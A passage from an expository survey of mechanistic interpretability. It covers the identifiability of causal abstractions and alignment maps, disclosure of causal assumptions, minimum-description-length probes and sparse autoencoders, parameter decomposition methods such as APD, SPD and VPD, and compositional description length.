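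The first experiments used the equality network. With rotations, the IIA of the pairwise algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the equality variables are easier to find earlier in the network. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so this apparent evidence about location disappeared. On an equality network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80% IIA. Simpler maps gradually did better as training progressed.

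Even the non-linear map failed on one algorithm, which stores a copy of x₁ and then computes the answer in a single step. IIA stayed near 50%. When trained on 1,000 examples, the map reached over 99% on those examples, presumably by memorising them, but with 1,280,000 it stayed at or below 55% even on its training data. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small to represent the complicated function the proof requires. The theorem therefore does not mean that every search with a flexible map will succeed.

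The second set of experiments used the IOI task and Pythia, a family of language models in several sizes, with saved copies from different stages of training. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The sentence about Mary and John is ABBA, so the answer is the first name. The models chose only between the two names, so guessing would score about 50%.

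The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task, while those with 31 million and 70 million did not. The non-linear map nevertheless reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. It also aligned the algorithm with the two small models after full training, though less accurately.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Rotations came close to perfect IIA only at the end, and their IIA rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

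A model that cannot do a task can score 100% because the map does the task for it. Each map was trained on a million interventions and could learn to put the model into whatever state produced the right name. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five versions of the 410-million-parameter model with different random starting weights, and aligned all but one. They suspect that better training of the map would have solved this.

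### Restricting the map

The simplest defence is to go back to using only rotations. A rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 adjustable numbers, so it cannot store a table of answers to a million interventions. But the restriction assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly, and an experiment that allows only linear maps cannot test that assumption. If a rotation fails, the variable may be absent or encoded non-linearly. Rotations are also vulnerable to parasite features. In the Pythia experiments they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can do part of the task.

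Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask which changes of coordinates preserve causal abstractions. They start from a representation in which each concept has its own block of coordinates, and consider interventions that set whole blocks. They prove that applying an invertible function within each block and then reordering the coordinates preserves every abstraction built on those blocks, as long as we keep track of which block each coordinate belongs to. Any other change breaks at least one such abstraction.

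Here is a change that mixes two blocks. Let x₁ and x₂ be bits that each represent one concept, and define

y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂, y₂ = x₂

No information is lost, since x₁ equals y₁ XOR y₂. But setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁ rather than setting a variable to a constant. The first concept now depends on both coordinates.

Non-linearity alone therefore does not destroy a variable's causal meaning. A non-linear function within a block is safe, while the linear map behind the gender example in the previous section was harmful because it mixed gender with number. However, the theorem by Zaghw and colleagues takes the blocks as given. A researcher can use it to determine which descriptions are equivalent to a correct one, but not to check whether the first description was correct.

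### New inputs and untrained baselines

Geiger and colleagues think that generalisation and prediction are the best way to examine disputes about which maps to allow. Sutter and colleagues tested generalisation on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, using sentences with names that were not in the map's training data. Even complex maps now failed on the untrained model, but on the trained model the non-linear map was still perfect and the rotation scored reasonably high. The map for the untrained model had apparently been fitted to particular names, while the trained model represents the order of the names in a way that carries over to new ones.

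New inputs do not always expose a bad alignment. The test inputs in the equality experiment were also new, since random vectors of real numbers almost never repeat. The map still scored over 80% on the untrained network, probably because it had learned to compare vectors in general. The false carry variable in Llama also worked on new sums. Testing on new inputs can therefore catch a map that has memorised examples, but not one that has learned a general rule for producing the right output.

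Another check is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, which shows how high the map can score without anything the network learned. When the training and test sentences shared names, the non-linear map scored 100% on both the trained and the untrained Pythia model, so its score on the trained model was no evidence that the model had learned the algorithm. When the test sentences used new names, the map scored much higher on the trained model, which shows that training had added something the map needed. But several algorithms may rely on the same information, and all of them could then beat the untrained baseline.

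Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to trust rotations because rotation scores follow the model's ability more closely, but they cannot justify this formally. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, since a sufficiently complex probe can learn a property by itself. One proposal was to count the bits needed to describe the probe, and a later section applies the same idea to alignment maps.

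### Asking authors to state their assumptions

If the results alone cannot identify an explanation, the rest of the argument has to come from assumptions. Joshi and colleagues ask authors to state the estimand, the interventions they allow, and the equivalence class that their evidence leaves. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a disclosure rule modelled on economics, where authors who claim a causal effect have to explain what makes it identifiable. Under their rule, a paper would:

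- say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim
- name the strategy for identifying the cause
- list the assumptions behind it
- test at least one of them
- explain how the conclusions would change if they were false

They also list typical assumptions for each method. Several of these have already failed in particular cases:

| Method | Assumption | Case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | the patch does not activate a dormant pathway | patching the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ in the toy network |
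| Sparse autoencoders | the activations have one true set of features, and training recovers it | autoencoders of different sizes find different features |
| Causal abstraction | the search finds real alignments, not artefacts | the non-linear map's IIA of 100% on untrained Pythia models |
| Probing with ablation | the ablation removes all of the information | x + y is still readable after deleting the first unit in the network with idle units |

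Lin and Liu describe an experiment in which Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the larger autoencoder's features were missing from the smaller one, and some of the larger one's features were combinations of the smaller one's. A low reconstruction error therefore does not identify a single list of features, so someone who attributes a behaviour to one feature has to argue for that choice separately.

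Lin and Liu audited ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some. Eight relied at least partly on a score, such as faithfulness, as if it settled the causal claim. One person did all the coding, and the papers were not a random sample. A second audit, of 30 papers, is much weaker evidence because its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and so could not have found a section in the body of a paper.

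Listing assumptions would not make a claim identifiable, and some of the proposed ones, such as "the search finds real alignments", nearly restate the conclusion. More specific assumptions are more useful because they suggest an experiment. For example, researchers could test the assumption that "this patch activates no dormant pathway" by comparing the patched activations with natural ones.

### The pragmatic reply

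Some researchers doubt that a unique explanation is worth pursuing. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for their ultimate goal and judge a method by how well it performs on them. As Méloux and colleagues point out, Wu and colleagues made a related argument when they defended DAS against the charge of illusion. They argued that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control a model. There is a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, so an engineer can use either.

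Joshi and colleagues object that success on a stand-in task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. They cite edits to a model's factual knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes built on sparse autoencoder features that fail on new kinds of data. If several internal explanations pass the original tests, some may fail on new data, and those tests cannot show which ones.

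A pragmatist can reply that broader testing revealed these failures, and that a proof of identifiability also depends on assumptions that may stop holding on new data. This seems right when the relevant tests are possible. Identifiability matters more when they are not, such as when a developer needs to predict a model's behavior in a situation nobody can reproduce beforehand. The developer can then at least use the proof to see which assumption to check.

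How fully the variables must be identified also depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier may work even if the recovered variables are an invertible linear mixture of the real ones, because a linear boundary is still linear after the mixing. Steering a model towards a concept requires identifying the right block of coordinates, but not the individual coordinates within it. Editing a single piece of knowledge without disturbing related ones requires identifying each variable separately.

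## Description length as a measure of an explanation

When several explanations of a network pass the same causal tests, one way to choose between them is to prefer the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, formalizes this preference. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) states the principle in broad terms: the best explanation of a set of data is the shortest description of that data.

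### Two-part codes

The simplest version splits the description into two parts:

L(data) = L(hypothesis) + L(data given hypothesis)

L is a length in bits. The first term is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and the second is the number needed to correct its errors.

For example, a 1,000-bit string might repeat 01 except for four flipped bits, two from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. Each hypothesis is a repeating pattern, described by ten bits for its length followed by the pattern itself. Ten more bits give the number of exceptions, and each exception takes ten bits for its position.

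| Hypothesis | L(hypothesis) | L(data given hypothesis) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 0 | 11 | 5,010 | 5,021 |
| Repeat 01 | 12 | 50 | 62 |
| Copy the whole string | 1,010 | 10 | 1,020 |

"Repeat 0" is the shortest hypothesis but needs 500 corrections. The copy needs none because it reproduces every bit, including the four flips. If the next 1,000 bits also contain four random flips, "repeat 01" will get four bits wrong and the copy will get about eight wrong, because it repeats the old flips too. Treating random fluctuations as a trend is overfitting, and *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes the two-part code as an automatic protection against it.

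A counting argument explains why short descriptions tend to generalise. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁶³ descriptions of 62 bits or less, so a random string almost never has one. Finding such a description is therefore strong evidence of a real regularity. The same reasoning limits how far a rule's error rate on new data can exceed its error rate on n independent training examples from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

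√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

for every rule at once, where L is the rule's length in bits. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is 6 percentage points for a 100-bit rule and 59 for a 10,000-bit rule. The longer rule may still generalise well, but the bound gives almost no assurance that it will.

The bound holds only if the code was fixed before anyone saw the data, because a code chosen afterward can make any hypothesis look simple. For example, adding a one-bit codeword for the exact string above would make the copy the shortest description. Choosing a code amounts to choosing a prior, because a hypothesis with prior probability p gets about −log₂ p bits. The length of a description in two general-purpose programming languages differs by at most the length of a translator between them, but a translator can easily be longer than 62 bits. Later forms of MDL, which Peter Grünwald's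 2007 book covers in detail, use codes that compress any data nearly as well as the best hypothesis in a family, but someone still has to choose the family.

### Allowing some error

The two-part code reproduces the data exactly. Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon, instead fixes a permitted error and looks for the fewest bits that stay within it. If we permit errors in 0.4% of the bits, "repeat 01" costs 12 bits and needs no list of exceptions. Even random coin flips become cheaper. Allowing a fraction D of them to be wrong (up to one half) lowers the minimum cost per flip from 1 bit to

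1 − H(D), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

so an error rate of 11% halves the cost.

In the two-part code, a detail is worth including if it saves more bits than it takes to describe. In rate-distortion theory, the analyst has to choose how much error to allow and how to measure it. For a network's activations, the error could be the squared distance from the true activations or the damage to the model's predictions. The two measures can favour different descriptions, because a tiny change to the activations in one direction may alter the output while a large change in another direction has no effect on it.

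### Probes scored by description length

A probe that predicts a property accurately may have found it in the activations or may have learned to work it out. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, scored probes in a way that takes this effort into account. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations x, but only Alice has the labels y. If both have the same probe, Alice can send the labels in

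−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits, where p is the probability the probe gives to the right label. The cost of the probe has to count as well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which still uses such probes, describes two ways to count it. The variational code adds a penalty for how far the distribution over the probe's weights has moved from a prior. The online code never sends the probe at all. Alice sends a first block of labels at full cost, both of them train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to encode the next block.

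Here is an invented example with 1,000 yes-or-no labels:

| Labels | Easy to extract | Hard to extract |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 101–200 | 20 bits | 90 bits |
| 201–400 | 20 bits | 120 bits |
| 401–1,000 | 60 bits | 60 bits |
| Total | 200 bits | 370 bits |

Both probes end up at 0.1 bits per label, so their final accuracy might not distinguish them. The extra 170 bits measure how much more the second probe had to learn from the labels. Voita and Titov found description length more informative and more stable than accuracy. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) used the online code to measure how hard it is to recover demographic information from a classifier's representations.

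A short code gives only associational evidence, since a property can be just as easy to decode from a unit that has no effect on the output.

### Choosing a sparse autoencoder by total bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use description length to choose the size and sparsity of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This time Bob has no activations. Alice sends him the feature values for each token, plus the decoder that turns features back into activations. If L₀ features are active on a token, out of D in the dictionary, and each value takes B bits, the features cost at most about

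L₀ (B + log₂ D)

bits per token. A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active features for the same error, but naming each one takes more bits. The usual sparsity penalty ignores this second cost.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three descriptions of GPT-2's activations, with B = 7:

| Description | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| An SAE with 25,000 features, 65 of them active | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
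| All 768 activations, sent directly | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 7 + 1,999 | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 for the last row, which is 7 times 1,999, but the formula adds the two numbers. With the correct sum, the SAE still has the shortest description, though by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favors the SAE because it captures only 93% of the variance.

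The formula leaves out the decoder because Alice sends it only once. This is reasonable for the SAE, whose decoder takes about 134 million bits, or 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens. But an autoencoder could memorise every activation vector in a billion-token dataset as its own feature. Identifying each vector would then take only 30 bits, so memorisation would score far better than the SAE under the formula. Memorisation scores worse only if the decoder is counted, because storing each vector takes 5,376 bits.

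To choose an SAE, Ayonrinde and colleagues fix a permitted error, as in rate-distortion, and train SAEs of different widths and sparsities that meet it. They round the feature values as coarsely as the permitted error allows, calculate the bits needed from how often each value occurs, and pick the SAE that needs the fewest bits in total. On MNIST, a dataset of images of handwritten digits, the widest and sparsest SAEs learned features that looked like whole digits, and the narrowest learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share. This result is intuitive, but it cannot show whether the method finds the features a network uses, because the SAEs were trained on images rather than a network's activations.

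Description length can also limit feature splitting, in which a larger SAE divides one feature into several narrower ones. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. An SAE can represent them separately, or it can learn three features that never occur together: A alone, B alone, and A with B.

| How often A and B occur together | Active features: two / three | Bits: two / three |
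|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.69 |

Sparsity favours three features in both cases, while description length favours them only when A and B usually occur together. The description-length calculation depends entirely on the statistics of the activations, so a different selection of texts could reverse the result without any change to the network.

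Ayonrinde and colleagues also recognise that compression alone does not make an explanation understandable. They therefore require independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several features is the sum of their separate explanations. They do not guarantee that the features are the true factors behind the activations.

The earlier network with idle units shows that a short description of activations can be badly misleading. Its hidden units hold x + y, x + y + z, and z, so any two determine the third. When x, y and z are random digits, coding the units separately takes 4.03, 4.35 and 3.32 bits respectively. The shortest complete description therefore consists of x + y and z, at 7.35 bits. But the output depends only on the x + y + z unit, which this description leaves out.

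### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition avoids this mistake by describing only the weights that affect the output. In the network with two idle units, we could delete every weight leading into them without changing any answer, so a description of the weights in use would not include those weights.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which writes all the network's weights θ as a sum of C components P₁, …, P_C. Each component can span several layers. The aim is for the network to need only a few simple components on any one input. The ideal cost of an input is

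Σ (log₂ C + α × total rank of the component)

summed over the active components. Here log₂ C is the cost of naming a component, and its rank counts the separate directions it reads from and writes to. α is the number of bits per direction.

This formula determines when two rank-one parts should count as one. Merging them saves log₂ C bits whenever both are active, but wastes α bits whenever only one is. With 1,024 components and α = 5, merging shortens the description if both parts are active more than half as often as only one is. The result depends on α, which the researcher chooses. If α is 0, everything merges into one component, the original network.

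Gradient descent cannot minimise a rank or a count directly, so APD trains on a substitute with three terms:

- the squared difference between θ and the sum of the components
- the error in the output when the network runs on only the k most important components, as estimated from gradients
- a smooth penalty that approximates the total rank of those components

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they largely knew. One stores 5 input features in 2 dimensions, and another stores 40 in 10. APD found one component per feature, pointing in almost exactly the right direction but about 7–11% too small. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could find at most 2 components in the first network and 10 in the second. APD also separated 100 simple functions that a network computes with 50 neurons, even when the neurons were spread over two layers.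 However, APD needed careful tuning, and each component took as much memory as the whole network.

A decomposition can add up to the right weights and give the right outputs without explaining the network. Braun and colleagues describe a fake decomposition made of unrelated networks, each an expert on one kind of input, plus a last component equal to θ minus all the others. The sum is exact, and one expert is enough for any input, but studying the experts teaches us nothing about the original network. Excluding such cases requires a causal test in which removing the inactive components, fully or partly and in any combination, must leave the output unchanged. The description-length formula cannot replace this test. The fake would score better under the formula if its experts were simple enough, because the formula counts the bits needed to name a component but not the bits needed to state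 its weights.

### Testing removals at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, built that test into the training. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which take much less memory. A small trained network then predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g, from 0 to 1, on each input. SPD multiplies the subcomponent by

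g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. Training penalises changes to the output and also penalises large values of g, so subcomponents keep a high g only if the output needs them. This replaces both the gradient estimates and the choice of k.

SPD recovered the parts of the toy networks more accurately than APD, with sizes within about 3% of the correct ones. It also worked on networks where APD had failed, including a three-layer version of the 100-function task. On the one-layer version, APD had split the output matrix into about 100 parts, one per function, while SPD treated it as a single part of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a poor choice of k. They had not been sure of the right answer for this matrix beforehand, so the toy model is weaker evidence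 here than where the mechanism was known.

### Larger models

Christensen and Smith (2025) extended SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered the two-step circuit of a toy induction head and found subcomponents in GPT-2 small for concepts such as "golf". In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed all of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model except its embeddings. Their method, VPD, adds an adversary that searches for the supposedly unimportant parts whose removal does the most damage, and a penalty on parts that do several unrelated jobs.

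About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and each token needed 205 of them on average. Keeping only those with non-zero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The adversary could do much more damage, with the divergence between the original and altered outputs reaching 0.83 after 20 steps of its search and 25 after 160. Some of this divergence may be harmless, because an adversary can remove every tiny interference that pushes the output one way and keep the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter doubted that transformers are sparse enough for a full explanation of this kind, though small ones might be.

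*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposes all 72 weight matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small and one matrix from Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The method splits each matrix into parts, ties each part to a sparse feature of the activations, and trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output. For the Qwen matrix, a language model given a set of examples for a part could pick out the one that did not belong 57% of the time, compared with 22% for parts found by VPD and 20% for guessing.

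Cao and colleagues measured whether the parts are interpretable and whether edits have localised effects. They dropped the requirements that the parts sum to the original weights and survive arbitrary removals, because these had mixed or negative effects on those measures. In Qwen, removing the parts linked to a feature concentrated the change on that feature 6.7 times as much as removing random parts did. But without the removal test, this result is weaker evidence that the parts are the network's own mechanisms.

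Even a perfect decomposition would describe the weights in use, which Bushnaq and colleagues call only a proxy for describing the computation. Simple parts can interact in complicated ways when a nonlinear function combines their outputs, and these objectives do not count the bits needed to explain that interaction. Compositional description length includes the bits needed to describe how the parts connect and to relate them to human concepts.

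## Description length for explanations built from parts

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) introduced compositional description length. The paper uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine, but readers can follow the main argument using only wiring diagrams.

### Models as wiring diagrams

The framework is based on compositional models, which are diagrams of boxes joined by wires, with a function for each box. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues adapted the concept from mathematical logic in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024).

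Their example predicts how slippery the ground outside a house will be. One box turns the season into an amount of rain, and another turns it into a sprinkler setting. A third box combines rain and sprinkler into wetness, and a fourth turns wetness into slipperiness. The diagram records only which boxes feed into which others, so a house in a wetter climate could have the same diagram with a different rainfall function.

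An interpretation gives the model two sets of labels. One goes on the diagram, where a wire might be "rain" and a box "average rainfall". The other goes on the functions and values, so that 12 on the rain wire means 12 mm and 1 on the sprinkler wire means "on". The two sets must agree, so a box's label has to describe the function the box computes. If the box labelled "average rainfall" returned the hours of daylight, the labelling would not count as an interpretation.

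Some parts may have no label. This is usually how analysis of a transformer starts, since we can draw its heads and layers as boxes without knowing what they mean. Tull and colleagues also do not specify what makes a term "human-friendly", so their framework relies on a vocabulary chosen in advance.

### Matching the parts as well as the output

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's, layer by layer, on the data of interest. The earlier network adds three digits by computing x + y first. An explanation that computes y + z first always gives the right total, but on (1, 2, 3) its intermediate value is 5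 and the network's is 3.

Matching intermediate values on ordinary inputs is still only associational evidence. In the network with idle units, one unit holds x + y and another holds z, so the explanation "add x and y, then add z" matches both perfectly even though the output uses neither. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also write that the explanation's causal structure should match the network's at every stage, but their formal definition does not require it.

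Gauderis and colleagues ask for more. Under their condition, compositional faithfulness, a reader must be able to rebuild each box's function from the explanation of that box. If f is the real function and f* is the reader's reconstruction, then

distance(f, f*) ≤ ε for every box

where the user chooses the distance and the tolerance ε. This rules out empty labels. "A mathematical function" is true of every box, but nobody could rebuild one from it.

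The condition catches the mistake about the idle units only if the distance covers activations that no input produces, as well as those from ordinary inputs. The real output box multiplies the three units by 0, 1 and 0, while a reader who believed the explanation would multiply them by 1, 0 and 1. The two functions always agree on ordinary inputs, because the second unit equals the sum of the other two. Gauderis and colleagues allow the distance to be measured with or without these extra activations, and note that measuring it over interventions makes the explanation causally faithful.

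They also argue that rebuilding every part necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. That is true when ε is zero. With any other tolerance, errors can grow along the wires. For example, if one box is off by 0.01 and the next multiplies its input by 100, the output is off by 1. A small ε for each box therefore doesn't remove the need to check the whole model.

A small ε also makes explanations long. If a box has 128 weights of 8 bits each and the weights follow no pattern, an explanation needs 1,024 bits for a reader to rebuild the box exactly. A label such as "detects dogs" contains far fewer, so it can be faithful only if the tolerance is loose or the distance ignores most of what the box does.

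### Counting the bits

Gauderis and colleagues treat the search for an explanation as a rate-distortion problem, with ε as the permitted error. Measuring the length of an explanation in human terms would need a human judge, so they replace it with a sum of two costs:

representation complexity = L(wiring) + Σ L(function of each box)

interpretation complexity = L(dictionary relating those functions to human concepts)

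They call the sum the compositional description length. For a fixed code, representation complexity depends only on the model, while interpretation complexity also depends on the reader. For example, the words "logistic regression" may be enough for a statistician, while someone else needs a page of explanation.

The sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest possible explanation, and the proof takes four steps:

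1. Because the two sets of labels agree, the explanation of the whole diagram is the meaning of the function that the whole diagram computes.
2. Anyone who has the wiring and the function of each box can assemble the whole function, so L(whole function) ≤ L(wiring) + Σ L(function of each box).
3. Anyone who has the whole function and the dictionary can work out its meaning, so L(explanation) ≤ L(whole function) + L(dictionary).
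4. Substituting step 2 into step 3 gives L(explanation) ≤ representation complexity + interpretation complexity.

(A fixed number of bits for the instructions "assemble" and "look up" is left out on both sides.)

Step 3 also requires the meaning of the whole to follow from the meanings of the parts and the wiring, because the dictionary has entries for the boxes but not for the whole, which the reader must work out. Tull and colleagues call an interpretation with this property functorial. They do not require it, because most models of interest in explainable AI lack a vocabulary with that much structure. Gauderis and colleagues also relax it in practice to allow for parts that nobody has explained yet, but the proof fails if there is an unexplained box in the middle of the diagram.

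By step 1, the explanation on the left-hand side of the bound depends only on the whole function and the dictionary. A rewrite of the model that changes neither leaves the left-hand side unchanged, however many bits it removes from the right-hand side. It does shorten the route from the parts to the explanation, which is useful because anyone who wants to check the explanation has to follow that route.

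### When a rewrite helps

A refinement replaces boxes with smaller diagrams that compute the same function, exactly or within a tolerance. Gauderis and colleagues call a refinement compressive if it does not increase representation complexity. Splitting one complicated box into several simple ones usually shortens the description of the functions but lengthens the description of the wiring, so the best diagram lies somewhere between a single box and many tiny ones.

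A compressive refinement can still make a model harder to understand. It might replace several boxes that line up with familiar concepts with one compact nonlinear box that has no familiar description. The parsimony criterion states when the exchange is worthwhile. With the same method of interpretation before and after, the compositional description length does not rise if and only if

bits saved in representation ≥ bits added in interpretation

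This follows from the definition by moving the terms of each kind to the same side. A rewrite that saves 300 bits but needs 400 more bits of dictionary fails the criterion by 100 bits. The criterion's usefulness is therefore limited by how well someone can measure the right-hand side, and Gauderis and colleagues do not propose a way to measure it.

### The animal-and-colour classifier

The worked example is a linear model that reads 64 input features and gives scores for two animals and two colours. The features arrive on three wires carrying 8, 24 and 32 numbers. Each weight takes 8 bits to describe, and each box or wire takes 16.

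The simplest diagram is a single box containing a 4 × 64 matrix. The original diagram has three boxes. Box f compresses the first two wires, 32 numbers in all, into 4. Box g turns those 4 numbers into the animal scores. Box h computes the colour scores from the same 4 numbers and the third wire, so in this diagram the colour scores depend on the animal pathway. In the refined diagram, h takes only the third wire as input.

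| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 3 × 16 = 48 | 4 × 64 × 8 = 2,048 | 2,096 bits |
| Three boxes, entangled | 10 × 16 = 160 | (4 × 32 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 36) × 8 = 1,664 | 1,824 bits |
| Three boxes, wire cut | 9 × 16 = 144 | (4 × 32 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 32) × 8 = 1,600 | 1,744 bits |

Cutting the wire removes one connection and the eight weights that h applied to it. The model's behaviour stays the same only if those weights had no effect, for instance because training left them at zero. Gauderis and colleagues add that the cut does not make any box harder to interpret, so it satisfies the parsimony criterion. They don't calculate the interpretation cost, but the claim is plausible here because h loses an irrelevant input and nothing else changes.

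They describe the code as naive and say that the direction of the inequalities matters more than the constants. The second step saves bits whatever the constants are, because it removes a wire and some weights. The first step depends on the constants. Going from one matrix to three boxes removes 48 weights but adds 7 boxes and wires, so it saves bits only if a box or wire takes less than about 6.9 times as many bits as a weight. If each weight took 2 bits, the single matrix would take 560 bits and the entangled diagram 576.

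The same code also favours a diagram that the paper does not consider. Since f and g are both linear, one 2 × 32 matrix can do the work of both. That leaves two separate boxes, one for animals and one for colours, with five wires:

7 × 16 + (2 × 32 + 2 × 32) × 8 = 1,136 bits

This is 608 bits shorter than the refined diagram and gives the same outputs. It is arguably also easier to understand, but it leaves out the four-number bottleneck that the original model computes before the animal scores. If a description only has to match the model's overall behaviour, the shortest one can omit a step that the model actually computes.

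### How closely each method tracks the original

Gauderis and colleagues sort existing interpretability methods by how tightly the rewritten model has to follow the original one:

| Method | What has to match the original | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output | there is no diagram to match | two models that compute the same function differently get the same explanation |
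| Analysis of attention heads | everything, because the parts are the network's own | functions that cross the boundaries between heads or share one head |
| Transcoders for single layers | each part separately, within a tolerance | regularities that span several parts |
| Attribution graphs across layers | only the behaviour of the whole | which original component does a given job |
| Weight-sparse transformers | nothing, because this is a new model | how any existing model works |

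The constraint loosens with each row, except for saliency maps, which have no diagram. A looser constraint gives more freedom to find simple parts, but we can infer less about the original network from claims about those parts.

An explanation can therefore be compositionally faithful to the rewritten model while the rewritten model matches the original only in its outputs. This happened with cross-layer transcoders in the toy model that computes a Boolean function in steps. Researchers who report compositional faithfulness need to state which of the two models they mean.

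The last row of the table has the best evidence that small descriptions help people. Gao and colleagues compared a weight-sparse transformer with a dense one that predicted text equally well, and found that the sparse model's circuits for simple Python tasks had about one-sixteenth as many connections. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text to determine how many brackets are needed to close a list. From this description, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a longer list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Longer lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

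Even so, they call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and each of the three circuits they explained in full took a researcher about a day. They also have preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between the two models' activations. This would let researchers use the method to explain the dense model, but it is still difficult to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and keep them interpretable.

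### Whether short descriptions are easy to understand

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* claims in its abstract that compression "theoretically guarantees" more concise, human-aligned explanations, but the guarantee depends on the code. Gauderis and colleagues call a code comonotonic if a model with a shorter representation is never harder to interpret. Under such a code, a compressive refinement always passes the parsimony criterion, because the bits saved are at least zero and the bits added are at most zero.

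That proof is correct, but its condition rules out the conflict that the criterion was meant to settle. Nobody has shown that any practical code is comonotonic. To construct such a code, a researcher would have to know how difficult people find each possible decomposition, and could then choose the easiest decomposition directly. The code in the classifier example is not comonotonic, as the paper acknowledges.

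The hope for a code that comes close rests on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism. Its strong form says that people can understand everything important about the behaviour of a system that has learned explanatory knowledge, as long as the system belongs to a certain class of complexity. The weak form, which Gauderis and colleagues use, replaces "everything" with "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define the class, and they say they do not argue that either form is true. They present the conjecture as something the field needs, because a network might rely on alien concepts, which no explanation could make understandable to people.

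A short description can still be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original document but no easier to read. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) similarly argues that an equation discovered from data by an algorithm, even one with only two terms, can be as opaque as a neural network if nobody can derive the terms from known physical principles. On this view, a short equation is useful mainly because someone may be able to interpret it later.

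Weight-sparse transformers show that the ranking also depends on what the code describes. Gao and colleagues estimate that specifying which weights are non-zero takes roughly L₀ log N bits, where L₀ is the number of non-zero weights and N is the total number of weights. Raising N while holding L₀ fixed therefore lengthens the description of the whole network, but in their experiments it made the circuits for individual tasks smaller. The experiments compared different trained models rather than refinements of one model, so they do not strictly break the comonotonic condition. But they suggest that the design with the shortest description of the whole network can differ from the design with the shortest description of one behaviour.

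Few studies directly measure how an explanation's length affects human understanding. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues of explanations that list visual concepts. The largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16 concepts, and accuracy was highest with at most 8. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommended a limit of 32. These results support keeping explanations short, but they do not show whether bits are the right unit of length, since eight unfamiliar concepts may be harder to use than twelve familiar ones.

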